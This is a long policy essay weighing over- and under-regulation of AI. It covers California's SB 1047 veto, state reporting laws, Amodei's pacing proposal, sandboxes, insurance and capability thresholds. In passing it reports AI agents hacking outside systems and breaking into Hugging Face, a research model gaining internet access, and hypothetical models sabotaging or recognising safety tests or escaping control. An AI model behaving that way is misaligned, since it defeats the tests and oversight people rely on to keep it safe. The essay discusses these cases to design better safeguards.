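Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gives a different reason for starting with light rules. In an October 2026 post, he predicts that governments will eventually regulate AI too much, and that overregulation will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) notes that he offered no data. Cowen also signed the statement that Cochrane attacked, so the two disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

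If restrictions tend to accumulate, a government that accepts a year's delay out of caution could end up with a much longer one. Cochrane says vague fears led some countries to shut off genetically modified food and nuclear power for a generation. Yet waiting can also lead to heavy regulation. Congress passed the strict 1962 drug law after the thalidomide disaster, and a serious AI accident could prompt similarly strict laws. Someone who fears overregulation therefore has a reason to support rules that impose little burden and make such an accident less likely.

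### Do restrictions end when they should?

Biologists once restricted their own research and later relaxed the rules. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976. It began to relax them within about three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions.

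Several things made this easier than usual. The agency could change its rules without a new law. The scientists who had asked for caution were also the ones it inconvenienced, so they had a reason to check whether it was still necessary. Most importantly, the rules allowed research into the danger. In 1979, government scientists in a high-security laboratory reported that a mouse virus was far less infectious when they put its DNA into bacteria.

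The Philippine ruling on Golden Rice is harder to correct because it also banned the field tests that might get it lifted. A pause on frontier AI could have the same problem if it stopped researchers from studying the most capable existing models. If it stopped only the training of stronger models, researchers could still study the existing ones.

Europe loosened part of its AI Act before the rules applied. A law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start of requirements for certain high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, as EconoTimes reports. This is evidence that AI rules can be loosened as well as tightened. But postponing a rule before companies have paid to comply with it is easier than repealing it afterwards. The delay could also be a mistake, since people treated unfairly by high-risk systems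 will wait another 12 to 16 months for the new protections.

Companies can end their own restrictions much faster. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1 and now trains frontier models without live internet access. In August it had also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training too. These cases show that a company can use a short pause to deal with a specific fault. A government may be slower to lift restrictions because a regulator, unlike OpenAI, doesn't lose money every day that training stops. That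 financial pressure could also make a company resume too early.

These cases don't show how long restrictions typically last, because all of them involve restrictions that were loosened. The saccharin label lasted 23 years, although it did little harm. Permissions can last even longer. Americans put lead in their petrol for about 50 years before the government began to limit it, and an AI model that hospitals and banks depended on could be just as hard to withdraw.

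## Do governments and companies lean towards too much caution or too little?

If AI companies or governments tend to err towards too much caution or too little, people can correct for that. But both have reasons to err in each direction.

### Why developers may take too much risk

A company that releases an AI model collects the revenue, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss. The earlier formula, K/(eL), gives a break-even probability of 1%. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the loss, its break-even probability rises to 10%. When the probability of the loss is between 1% and 10%, the company profits by skipping a precaution that would be worthwhile for society. Courts can narrow this gap by awarding damages, up to what the company can pay.

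Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend three more months on safety tests. The table gives one company's profit, assuming that accidents will drive away some customers if both release immediately:

| | The rival tests for longer | The rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **The company tests for longer** | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| **The company releases now** | $14 billion | $7 billion |

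The company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release now and earn $7 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A law that made both companies wait would leave both better off, so an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while racing without it.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and the method probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. He also admits that a leading company, which has the most influence on its rivals,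 speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This suggests too little caution, but reporters are much more likely to hear about warnings that came true than about groundless ones. It would help to know how many warnings OpenAI received and how many it acted on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

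### California's veto

Governments can have similar incentives. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the technology industry's intense lobbying against the bill. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blames the veto on that lobbying and on companies' fear of liability. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom pointed out that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state gets a large share of the industry's jobs and taxes, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who live elsewhere.

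On the opposing account, the bill was badly designed. Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* that it would damage the American AI "ecosystem", especially smaller developers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, replied that developers would have needed only "reasonable safeguards" and that the requirement to be able to shut a model down didn't cover open models once they had left the developer's control.

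Some people who wanted regulation also had doubts about the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that it still had "substantial problems" after California's legislators amended it. Anthropic (2024), which had obtained many of the amendments it asked for, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company wasn't certain of this.

The year after the veto, California passed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. The vetoed bill was stronger and would have required safeguards and exposed developers to liability. If poor design had been the only obstacle, one might have expected a better-designed bill of similar strength. CalMatters (2025) also reports that the technology laws California passed in 2025 were often watered down. This suggests that lobbying mattered.

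But there was also a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had found that low-value requirements in its own safety policy could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the policy missed some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. The veto is therefore good evidence of pressure towards underreaction, but weaker evidence that Newsom made the wrong decision.

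### Washington and the race with China

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) describes new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change from an approach that put speed ahead of guardrails to beat China. On September 29, after a series of safety failures, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding", so it does little to change the profits in the table above.

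Countries face the same dilemma as companies. David Sacks argues that a federal AI agency would make new models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage, because China wouldn't accept similar limits. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content. Those rules show that China is willing to regulate AI, but they don't show that it would slow down its most capable models.

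Not all American politicians lean towards permission, however. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Trump administration briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. According to Kahn's newsletter, this helped prompt British officials to study how losing access to the best models would affect their economy and security. So the same government can rely on promises for safety at home while being quick to restrict exports.

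### Why people may demand too much caution

In a 2002 article, Sunstein coined the term *probability neglect* for people's tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid an electric shock, people would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

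A voter who vividly imagines AI killing everyone might similarly want the same restrictions whether the chance was 10% or one in a million. This is a good reason to distrust the strength of people's fears, but it isn't evidence that the actual probability is low, and many experts' estimates aren't tiny. Hopes can be vivid too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a story like that could make readers overestimate how much sooner AI will bring cures. Few people vividly imagine a hiring program that rejects slightly too many applicants, so probability neglect may also lead to too little caution about everyday harms.

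*Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) describes another bias, *algorithm aversion*, in which people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's and may choose the human even when the machine makes fewer. For example, if recruiters wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and a program wrongly rejects 5%, banning the program for its errors would double the number of people treated unfairly. Zhang also criticises China's 2023 rules on generative AI for setting a zero-risk standard, which could turn ChatGPT into a "'Sorry'GPT" that refuses too many requests.

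Zhang is right that regulators should compare AI with what people would actually use instead. He also claims that companies sometimes regulate themselves well, but this is less reassuring for frontier models. He thinks self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement, and users can't see what AI agents do inside a developer's test environment.

As with drugs, officials can also expect more blame for a visible AI accident than for a cure that never appeared. Kahn describes the American public's view of AI as overwhelmingly negative, which gives politicians another reason to restrict it.

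### Do the rules favour large companies?

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. If every AI developer had to pay for a $20 million annual audit, a company with $50 million in sales would lose 40% of its revenue. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, would lose about 0.03%. A large company might therefore support a rule that does little for safety, because the rule would keep competitors out. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* suggests that Altman had this motive when he called for a central AI regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of the same motive, as does Sacks.

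Amodei answers the charge that he wants to crush startups by saying that Anthropic supports exemptions for smaller companies. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and he says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. In an August post that Kahn quotes, he says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. This is a fairly good answer, but it leaves the gap that Newsom complained about, since a small company might build a dangerous model. Legislators who exempt small companies to avoid overreacting may therefore do too little about some of them.

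Kahn adds that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that regulation doesn't have to end competition, but opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model. Amodei thinks the need for computing power tends to concentrate the AI industry, so a few companies might dominate it even without regulation.

Capture can also make rules too weak. In August, the White House discussed its framework for vetting new models with leading AI companies but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nolan (2026) reports the resulting complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Participation is voluntary, so the framework might not stop a dangerous release, but it could still give the companies that have seen it an advantage.

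### Should Amodei's company help to set the pace?

Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For example, requiring every developer to adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses would burden its rivals more.

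Karpf's most specific objection is to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who would work inside an AI company and check its safety practices. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some banks have. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and so would have a reason not to offend the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

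Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, still wants AI to slow down. He would make companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforce this strictly, so that they slow themselves down to avoid ruinous fines. In the earlier example, this would raise the company's share of the loss from a tenth towards the whole and lower its break-even probability from 10% towards 1%.

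Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He says people in Silicon Valley tend to see all regulation as capture, while others see it as a limit on corporate power. He thinks which view is right depends on what a rule contains. He is correct, and that's a good reason to examine his proposals one at a time.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed. These rules would bind Anthropic too. Karpf's comparison with Enron fits the embedded evaluators better, at least while Anthropic can dismiss them at will. Amodei does want governments to require other frontier companies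 to match this commitment, and a legal requirement with penalties would answer much of Karpf's objection.

### The preparedness paradox

People who prevent a disaster can look as if they worried about nothing, which is called the *preparedness paradox*. The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs. When January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided that the danger had been a hoax.

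The quiet new year in 2000 was weak evidence that the Y2K repairs were unnecessary. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the bug would cause widespread failures without repairs, and that repairs had a 90% chance of preventing them. After the quiet new year, they should lower the 50% only to about 47%, because they already expected a quiet new year whether or not the bug was dangerous.

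Organisations that did few repairs provide better evidence, as the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States but had few serious problems. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had done nothing, yet the government's Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer trouble on the first working day of 2000, roughly the usual number. If a serious bug had only a 20% chance of leaving such organisations unharmed, the 50% probability that the bug was serious should fall to about 17%.

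Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries depended less on computers and that everyone benefited when large software companies fixed their products. Some faults were also real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome. It was probably worth repairing the systems that banks, hospitals and power companies relied on. For many less important systems, Quiggin was probably right that it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

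The paradox can lead to too little caution or too much. If voters think a successful precaution was a waste of money, they may refuse the next one. But defenders of a useless precaution can always say that it worked. Comparing AI developers that take a precaution with those that don't could help settle such arguments about small, frequent failures, but not about a catastrophe.

### How far to correct for a bias

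The clearest bias is towards too little caution among frontier developers deciding alone about dangers to other people. Even a careful executive loses business by slowing down alone, so the bias doesn't require greed or dishonesty. Executives would die too if AI killed everyone, but they have no financial reason to consider the other eight billion deaths. Voluntary federal measures leave most of this commercial pressure in place, so in late 2026 the United States probably leans towards doing too little about the risks of frontier models.

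It is much harder to tell which way governments lean on everyday uses of AI. Algorithm aversion and public hostility push them to restrict too much, while lobbying and the invisibility of many victims push them to restrict too little. A serious accident could also quickly change the balance.

Even when a bias is clear, we can't infer from it how large the resulting mistakes are, and frontier models have no long record of accidents to measure them against. Several organizations may also correct for the same bias. If a developer estimates a 1% risk and doubles it to allow for its own optimism, and an outside auditor and then a regulator each double it again, the 1% becomes 8%. Anyone who adjusts an estimate should therefore publish the original figure as well.

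## Which AI rules limit the cost of being wrong either way?

A government may not know how large the risk from AI is, or whether its own officials tend to overreact or underreact to it. It can still compare rules by how much each would waste if the risk turns out to be small and how much harm each would prevent if the risk turns out to be large.

### Three rules compared

Take a disaster that would cost $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world economy produces in a year. One possible rule makes developers report serious accidents. Another makes them wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A third bans the most capable systems for many years. The earlier formula, K/(eL), gives the break-even probability of each. The costs (K) and the shares of the loss averted (e) are illustrative:

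| | Incident reporting | Waiting period | Long ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the rule (K)** | $0.1 billion | $50 billion | $2 trillion |
| **Share of the loss averted (e)** | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| **Break-even probability** | 0.02% | 1% | 5.7% |
| **Loss that remains if the disaster comes** | $49.5 trillion | $45 trillion | $15 trillion |
| **Average gain if the risk is 0.1%** | $0.4 billion | −$45 billion | −$1,965 billion |
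| **Average gain if the risk is 10%** | $50 billion | $450 billion | $1,500 billion |

Incident reporting is the cheapest rule, and it is worth having even if the chance of disaster is only 1 in 5,000. But it also prevents the least harm, so someone who thinks the chance is 10% should find it badly inadequate.

A rule can do better than break even and still be a worse choice than another rule. At a risk of 6%, the ban gains $100 billion on average, but the waiting period gains $250 billion. The ban is better than the waiting period only if the risk is above 6.5%. A government could adopt both reporting and the waiting period.

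The ban's threshold is also the most sensitive to what the analyst counts. If the ban caused 1.6 million deaths by delaying cures (the lowest figure in the earlier table of medical losses), its cost would rise by $10 trillion at $6.25 million per life, and its threshold would rise from 5.7% to 34%. If the disaster were human extinction, a $50 quadrillion loss by the same method, the threshold would be far below 1% even with those deaths included.

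### Reporting laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have all passed the least burdensome kind of AI law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities and risks, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the law requires neither a fixed testing regime nor a way to shut a model down. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

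New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists New York's dates and deadlines. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other two states do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

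| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | From January 2028 |

Illinois also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). These summaries give the state some information about risks that an approval system would miss if it checked models only before they went on sale.

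The penalties are small for a company the size of Anthropic. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its annualized revenue as of August, Anthropic takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry a developer more than a fine. A reporting deadline also does little good until the company notices the incident, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

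The audits have a different weakness. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe them as checks on whether developers comply with the act, but a developer could comply fully and still have a plan that was too weak. Stout warns that under a proposal for licensed private verifiers, the companies being assessed would pay the verifiers, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. Auditors in Illinois could also face pressure to keep their clients happy.

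Light rules may also give false comfort. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles, calls it "foundational but limited", and questions whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks. If voters and legislators think a reporting law has solved the problem, they may not pass a stronger one. In the illustrative case, reporting averts 1% of the loss and the waiting period averts 10%. If the reporting law made legislators more than 10 percentage points less likely to adopt the waiting period, it would do more harm than good.

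So far there is little sign that passing a reporting law makes stricter rules less likely. Illinois copied California's law within a year and added audits, and Governor Newsom returned to parts of the bill he had vetoed. Reports of accidents can also persuade legislators that a stricter rule is necessary, which may avert much more of the loss than the 1% that reporting averts directly.

Developers also complain about having to follow different laws in different states. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork". But a company can reuse much of its work because the three laws share most of their definitions and thresholds. The burden would grow if states started to require conflicting safeguards.

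### Amodei's outline for a law

In the essay he published on November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a much stronger law, with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
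- Every company would have embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones. Amodei would start the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it. Companies could keep selling the new model and using it for safety research, so the only loss for most customers would be a delay in getting the next model. A waiting period can therefore do much less harm than a ban.

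The wait is useful only if someone examines the model during that time and the results can be acted on. If an evaluator found on day 40 that a model was sabotaging its own safety tests, an agency would need the power to extend the wait or block the model. The five parts depend on each other, so a legislature that adopted only the wait would get much less protection from it.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. A developer could make a series of small improvements and argue that no single model was "significantly" more capable than the last. If it sold access to the model during the wait, a rival might use it for the forbidden research. Inspectors would have to distinguish that research from ordinary work such as filtering data, which companies have done with AI for years.

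Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, waiting 14 days per generation would delay the escape by 84 days. By the same calculation, the legal version would delay it by about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. These are upper estimates, because a company could keep making progress with its older models while it waited.

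Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a good reason to want a law that binds every leading company.

The power to block training is the part most likely to lead to a damaging overreaction. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes it as close to "a license to train", since an agency could stop a model even without imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A right of appeal and a deadline for the agency would also help, because blocking a safe model for a month would do far less harm than blocking it for years.

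OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people, and developers would raise those limits as they showed that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders give the government no role and propose no means of enforcement. Without enforcement, each company would still have the commercial reasons to go faster described in the last section.

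### A trial before general release

Britain's financial regulator started a regulatory sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 regulators now use these supervised trials for financial products. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments should treat risky AI the same way. In the two-stage policy they propose, a regulator first decides whether a system can go straight on sale or needs a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a general release or withdraw the system.

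Some researchers say that when they first presented their idea, many people found it implausible that an AI company would limit its own release to learn about the risks. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which it first offered only to selected organisations. Sam Altman has said that the way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". In the researchers' model, he is partly right because use reveals harms, but a developer would ship to too many people at once.

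When a company's actions harm other people, economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm, which gives the company a reason to avoid causing it. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax fails when the company is more optimistic than the regulator.

Suppose a system would earn its developer $2 billion, and the regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of doing $30 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $3 billion, so the developer shouldn't release it to everyone yet. If the developer must pay for any harm, it will hold the system back if it also thinks the chance is 10%, but release it if it thinks the chance is 2%, because it then expects to pay only $600 million.

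Multiplying the tax by five would stop this developer. It would also stop a realistic developer from releasing a system whose true chance of harm was 2%, because that developer would expect to pay $3 billion for a product worth $2 billion. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know how optimistic each developer was. It couldn't find out by asking, because developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

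Limited liability makes the problem worse. If the developer has only $5 billion, it can't pay for $30 billion of harm. Even if that harm has a 10% chance of happening, the developer expects to pay only $500 million, so it releases the system.

A regulator could instead charge the expected $3 billion in advance, which would prevent the release. But a charge of this kind works badly for deciding how large a trial should be. Suppose the chance of learning whether the system is harmful is the square root of the share of people who use it, so that a trial with 9% of people has a 30% chance of giving an answer. Guerreiro and colleagues' formula for the best share then becomes

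share = (Λ/2)²

where Λ (lambda) is the expected future gain from having the answer, divided by the expected net harm of giving everybody the system now. If the regulator puts Λ at 0.6, the trial should include 9% of people. A developer who puts it at 1.2 would include 36%. No single tax rate gives the right trial for every developer, because more optimistic developers need a higher one. A simple limit of 9% works for all developers who are at least as optimistic as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

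This is a good argument for trials of hiring programs, medical advice and many other products. It applies less well to frontier models, because it depends on harm being proportional to the number of users. A hiring program used by 1% of employers probably does about 1% of the damage. But one customer could use a frontier model to make a weapon, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so in a test, before the most capable model had any customers.

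The first stage must also be reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if it isn't, the regulator should simply permit systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. A developer could never end a trial that involved publishing a model's weights, so a sandbox for frontier models would have to keep the weights secret and start with tests on isolated computers.

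Trials can also burden small companies. Guerreiro and colleagues leave the fixed cost of a trial out of their main model, but note that with it, some systems would be neither tested nor released. For example, no company would run a $10 million trial for a product that would earn $8 million, even if the product was probably safe. A government could pay for some trials, or require them only for products that could do serious harm. Exempting every small company, as the state laws largely do, would leave the gap Newsom complained about. Amodei's outline would narrow that gap by covering companies according to how close they are to the frontier.

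### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's opinion of the risk with an insurer's. If an insurer thought a model had a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, it would charge at least $100 million. If better monitoring halved that chance, the premium could fall by $50 million, so even an optimistic developer would have a reason to spend up to that much on monitoring.

Insurance can also make people more careless, since the insurer will pay for the damage. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can more than offset this by inspecting their customers, setting conditions and charging more for risky behavior. He works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the research. He also describes failures in which insurers charged too little to win business or encouraged customers to hide information.

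Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. A single insurer wouldn't need to undercut competitors. Each developer would also have a reason to object to another's carelessness, because they would share the losses. But the developers might instead agree to tolerate each other's carelessness, and they could use the insurer to keep smaller rivals out, so an outside regulator would still need to watch it.

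The hardest problem is estimating the risk. If honest estimates for the $10 billion loss ranged from 0.1% to 10%, the basic premium could range from $10 million to $1 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they don't trust their own estimates. No insurer could pay for a $50 trillion disaster, so insurance suits large but survivable accidents, such as a cyberattack on a group of hospitals. Premiums for these accidents would still be based on guesswork, but they would make the developer pay something for the risk.

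Amodei wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they obey every safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this and that liability isn't enough on its own. Keeping liability makes sense because legislators will fail to anticipate some harms, and a company that could avoid all lawsuits by complying with safety laws would have little reason to look for those harms.

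### Making society harder to damage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits on access are hard to enforce and concentrate AI in a few hands, so a single failure could do more damage. Making society more resilient would mean repairing software, protecting the power grid and screening orders for dangerous DNA.

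Stout, who fears that broad oversight would slow the spread of defensive AI, also thinks security comes from many separate defences.

Much of this work would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. Suppose a government spent $20 billion on protecting hospitals and power companies from hackers, and this would avert 1% of the $50 trillion loss in a disaster. The spending would break even at a 4% chance of disaster. If it also prevented $15 billion of ordinary computer crime, its net cost would fall to $5 billion and the break-even chance to 1%. Better defences also protect against foreign and stolen models, which domestic restrictions can't control.

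The weakness of relying on resilience is that some attacks may be much easier than defending against them. A software company can repair a bug in days, but nobody can vaccinate a whole country that quickly. Defenders might also be unable to contain an AI system that was better than they were at finding weaknesses. Narayanan would probably question how soon such a system could appear. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra discusses his view that the outside world slows AI down, because developers must wait for results from real use and people may not want to be test subjects. This is plausible for self-driving cars but less reassuring for AI that improves other AI, since much of that work takes place on a developer's own computers.

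Resilience and restrictions can also support each other. A 60-day delay is worth more if hospitals spend the 60 days repairing their software.

### Rules that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, says he and most of the signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown. An end date in the law would make it harder to forget that the slowdown was meant to be temporary.

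Suppose the illustrative $2 trillion ban would last ten years and cost $200 billion a year. If researchers showed after two years that the danger was negligible, ending the ban then would save $1.6 trillion. A sunset clause would require the ban's supporters to win a majority to renew it. Without one, opponents would need a majority to repeal it, and companies that had done well under the ban might resist.

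Sunset clauses protect people from overreaction but increase the risk of underreaction. A deadlocked legislature could let a necessary rule lapse, and the industry could try to weaken the rule at each renewal. Sunset clauses therefore suit expensive rules much better than cheap ones. If the risk of disaster is 1%, letting the reporting rule lapse saves $100 million but gives up $5 billion of expected protection.

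### Rules that tighten when tests find danger

A legislature can also pass a strict rule now and apply it only when a model reaches a measured level of capability. If the chance of danger is 5%, banning the system immediately would lose $250 billion on average, using the figures in the first table. If the government instead banned it only after it failed a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones, the ban would take effect 13.5% of the time. It would cost $270 billion on average and prevent an average of $1.4 trillion in losses, for a net gain of about $1.1 trillion. The probability of danger at which a ban breaks even would fall from 5.7% to about 0.75%.

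The result depends on how well the test works. If models learned to recognise the test and it caught only 20% of the dangerous ones, the average gain would fall to $140 billion, below the waiting period's $200 billion. The calculation also assumes that the test comes before the disaster, so developers would have to run it during training and before internal use.

Whether SB 53 covers a company depends on computing power and revenue. Both are easy to measure, but neither shows what a model can do, and better training methods may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers thresholds based on capability. Such thresholds give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, because they can continue once they do, whereas a limit on computing power slows careful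 and careless developers equally.

Capability is harder to measure reliably, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the official test, or stop just below the threshold and add the missing ability later. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and retesting a model after each major update. They should also publish in advance what happens when a model crosses a threshold. If they had to negotiate the response afterwards, the developer would already have spent billions of dollars on the model and would have a strong incentive to argue that the test was wrong.
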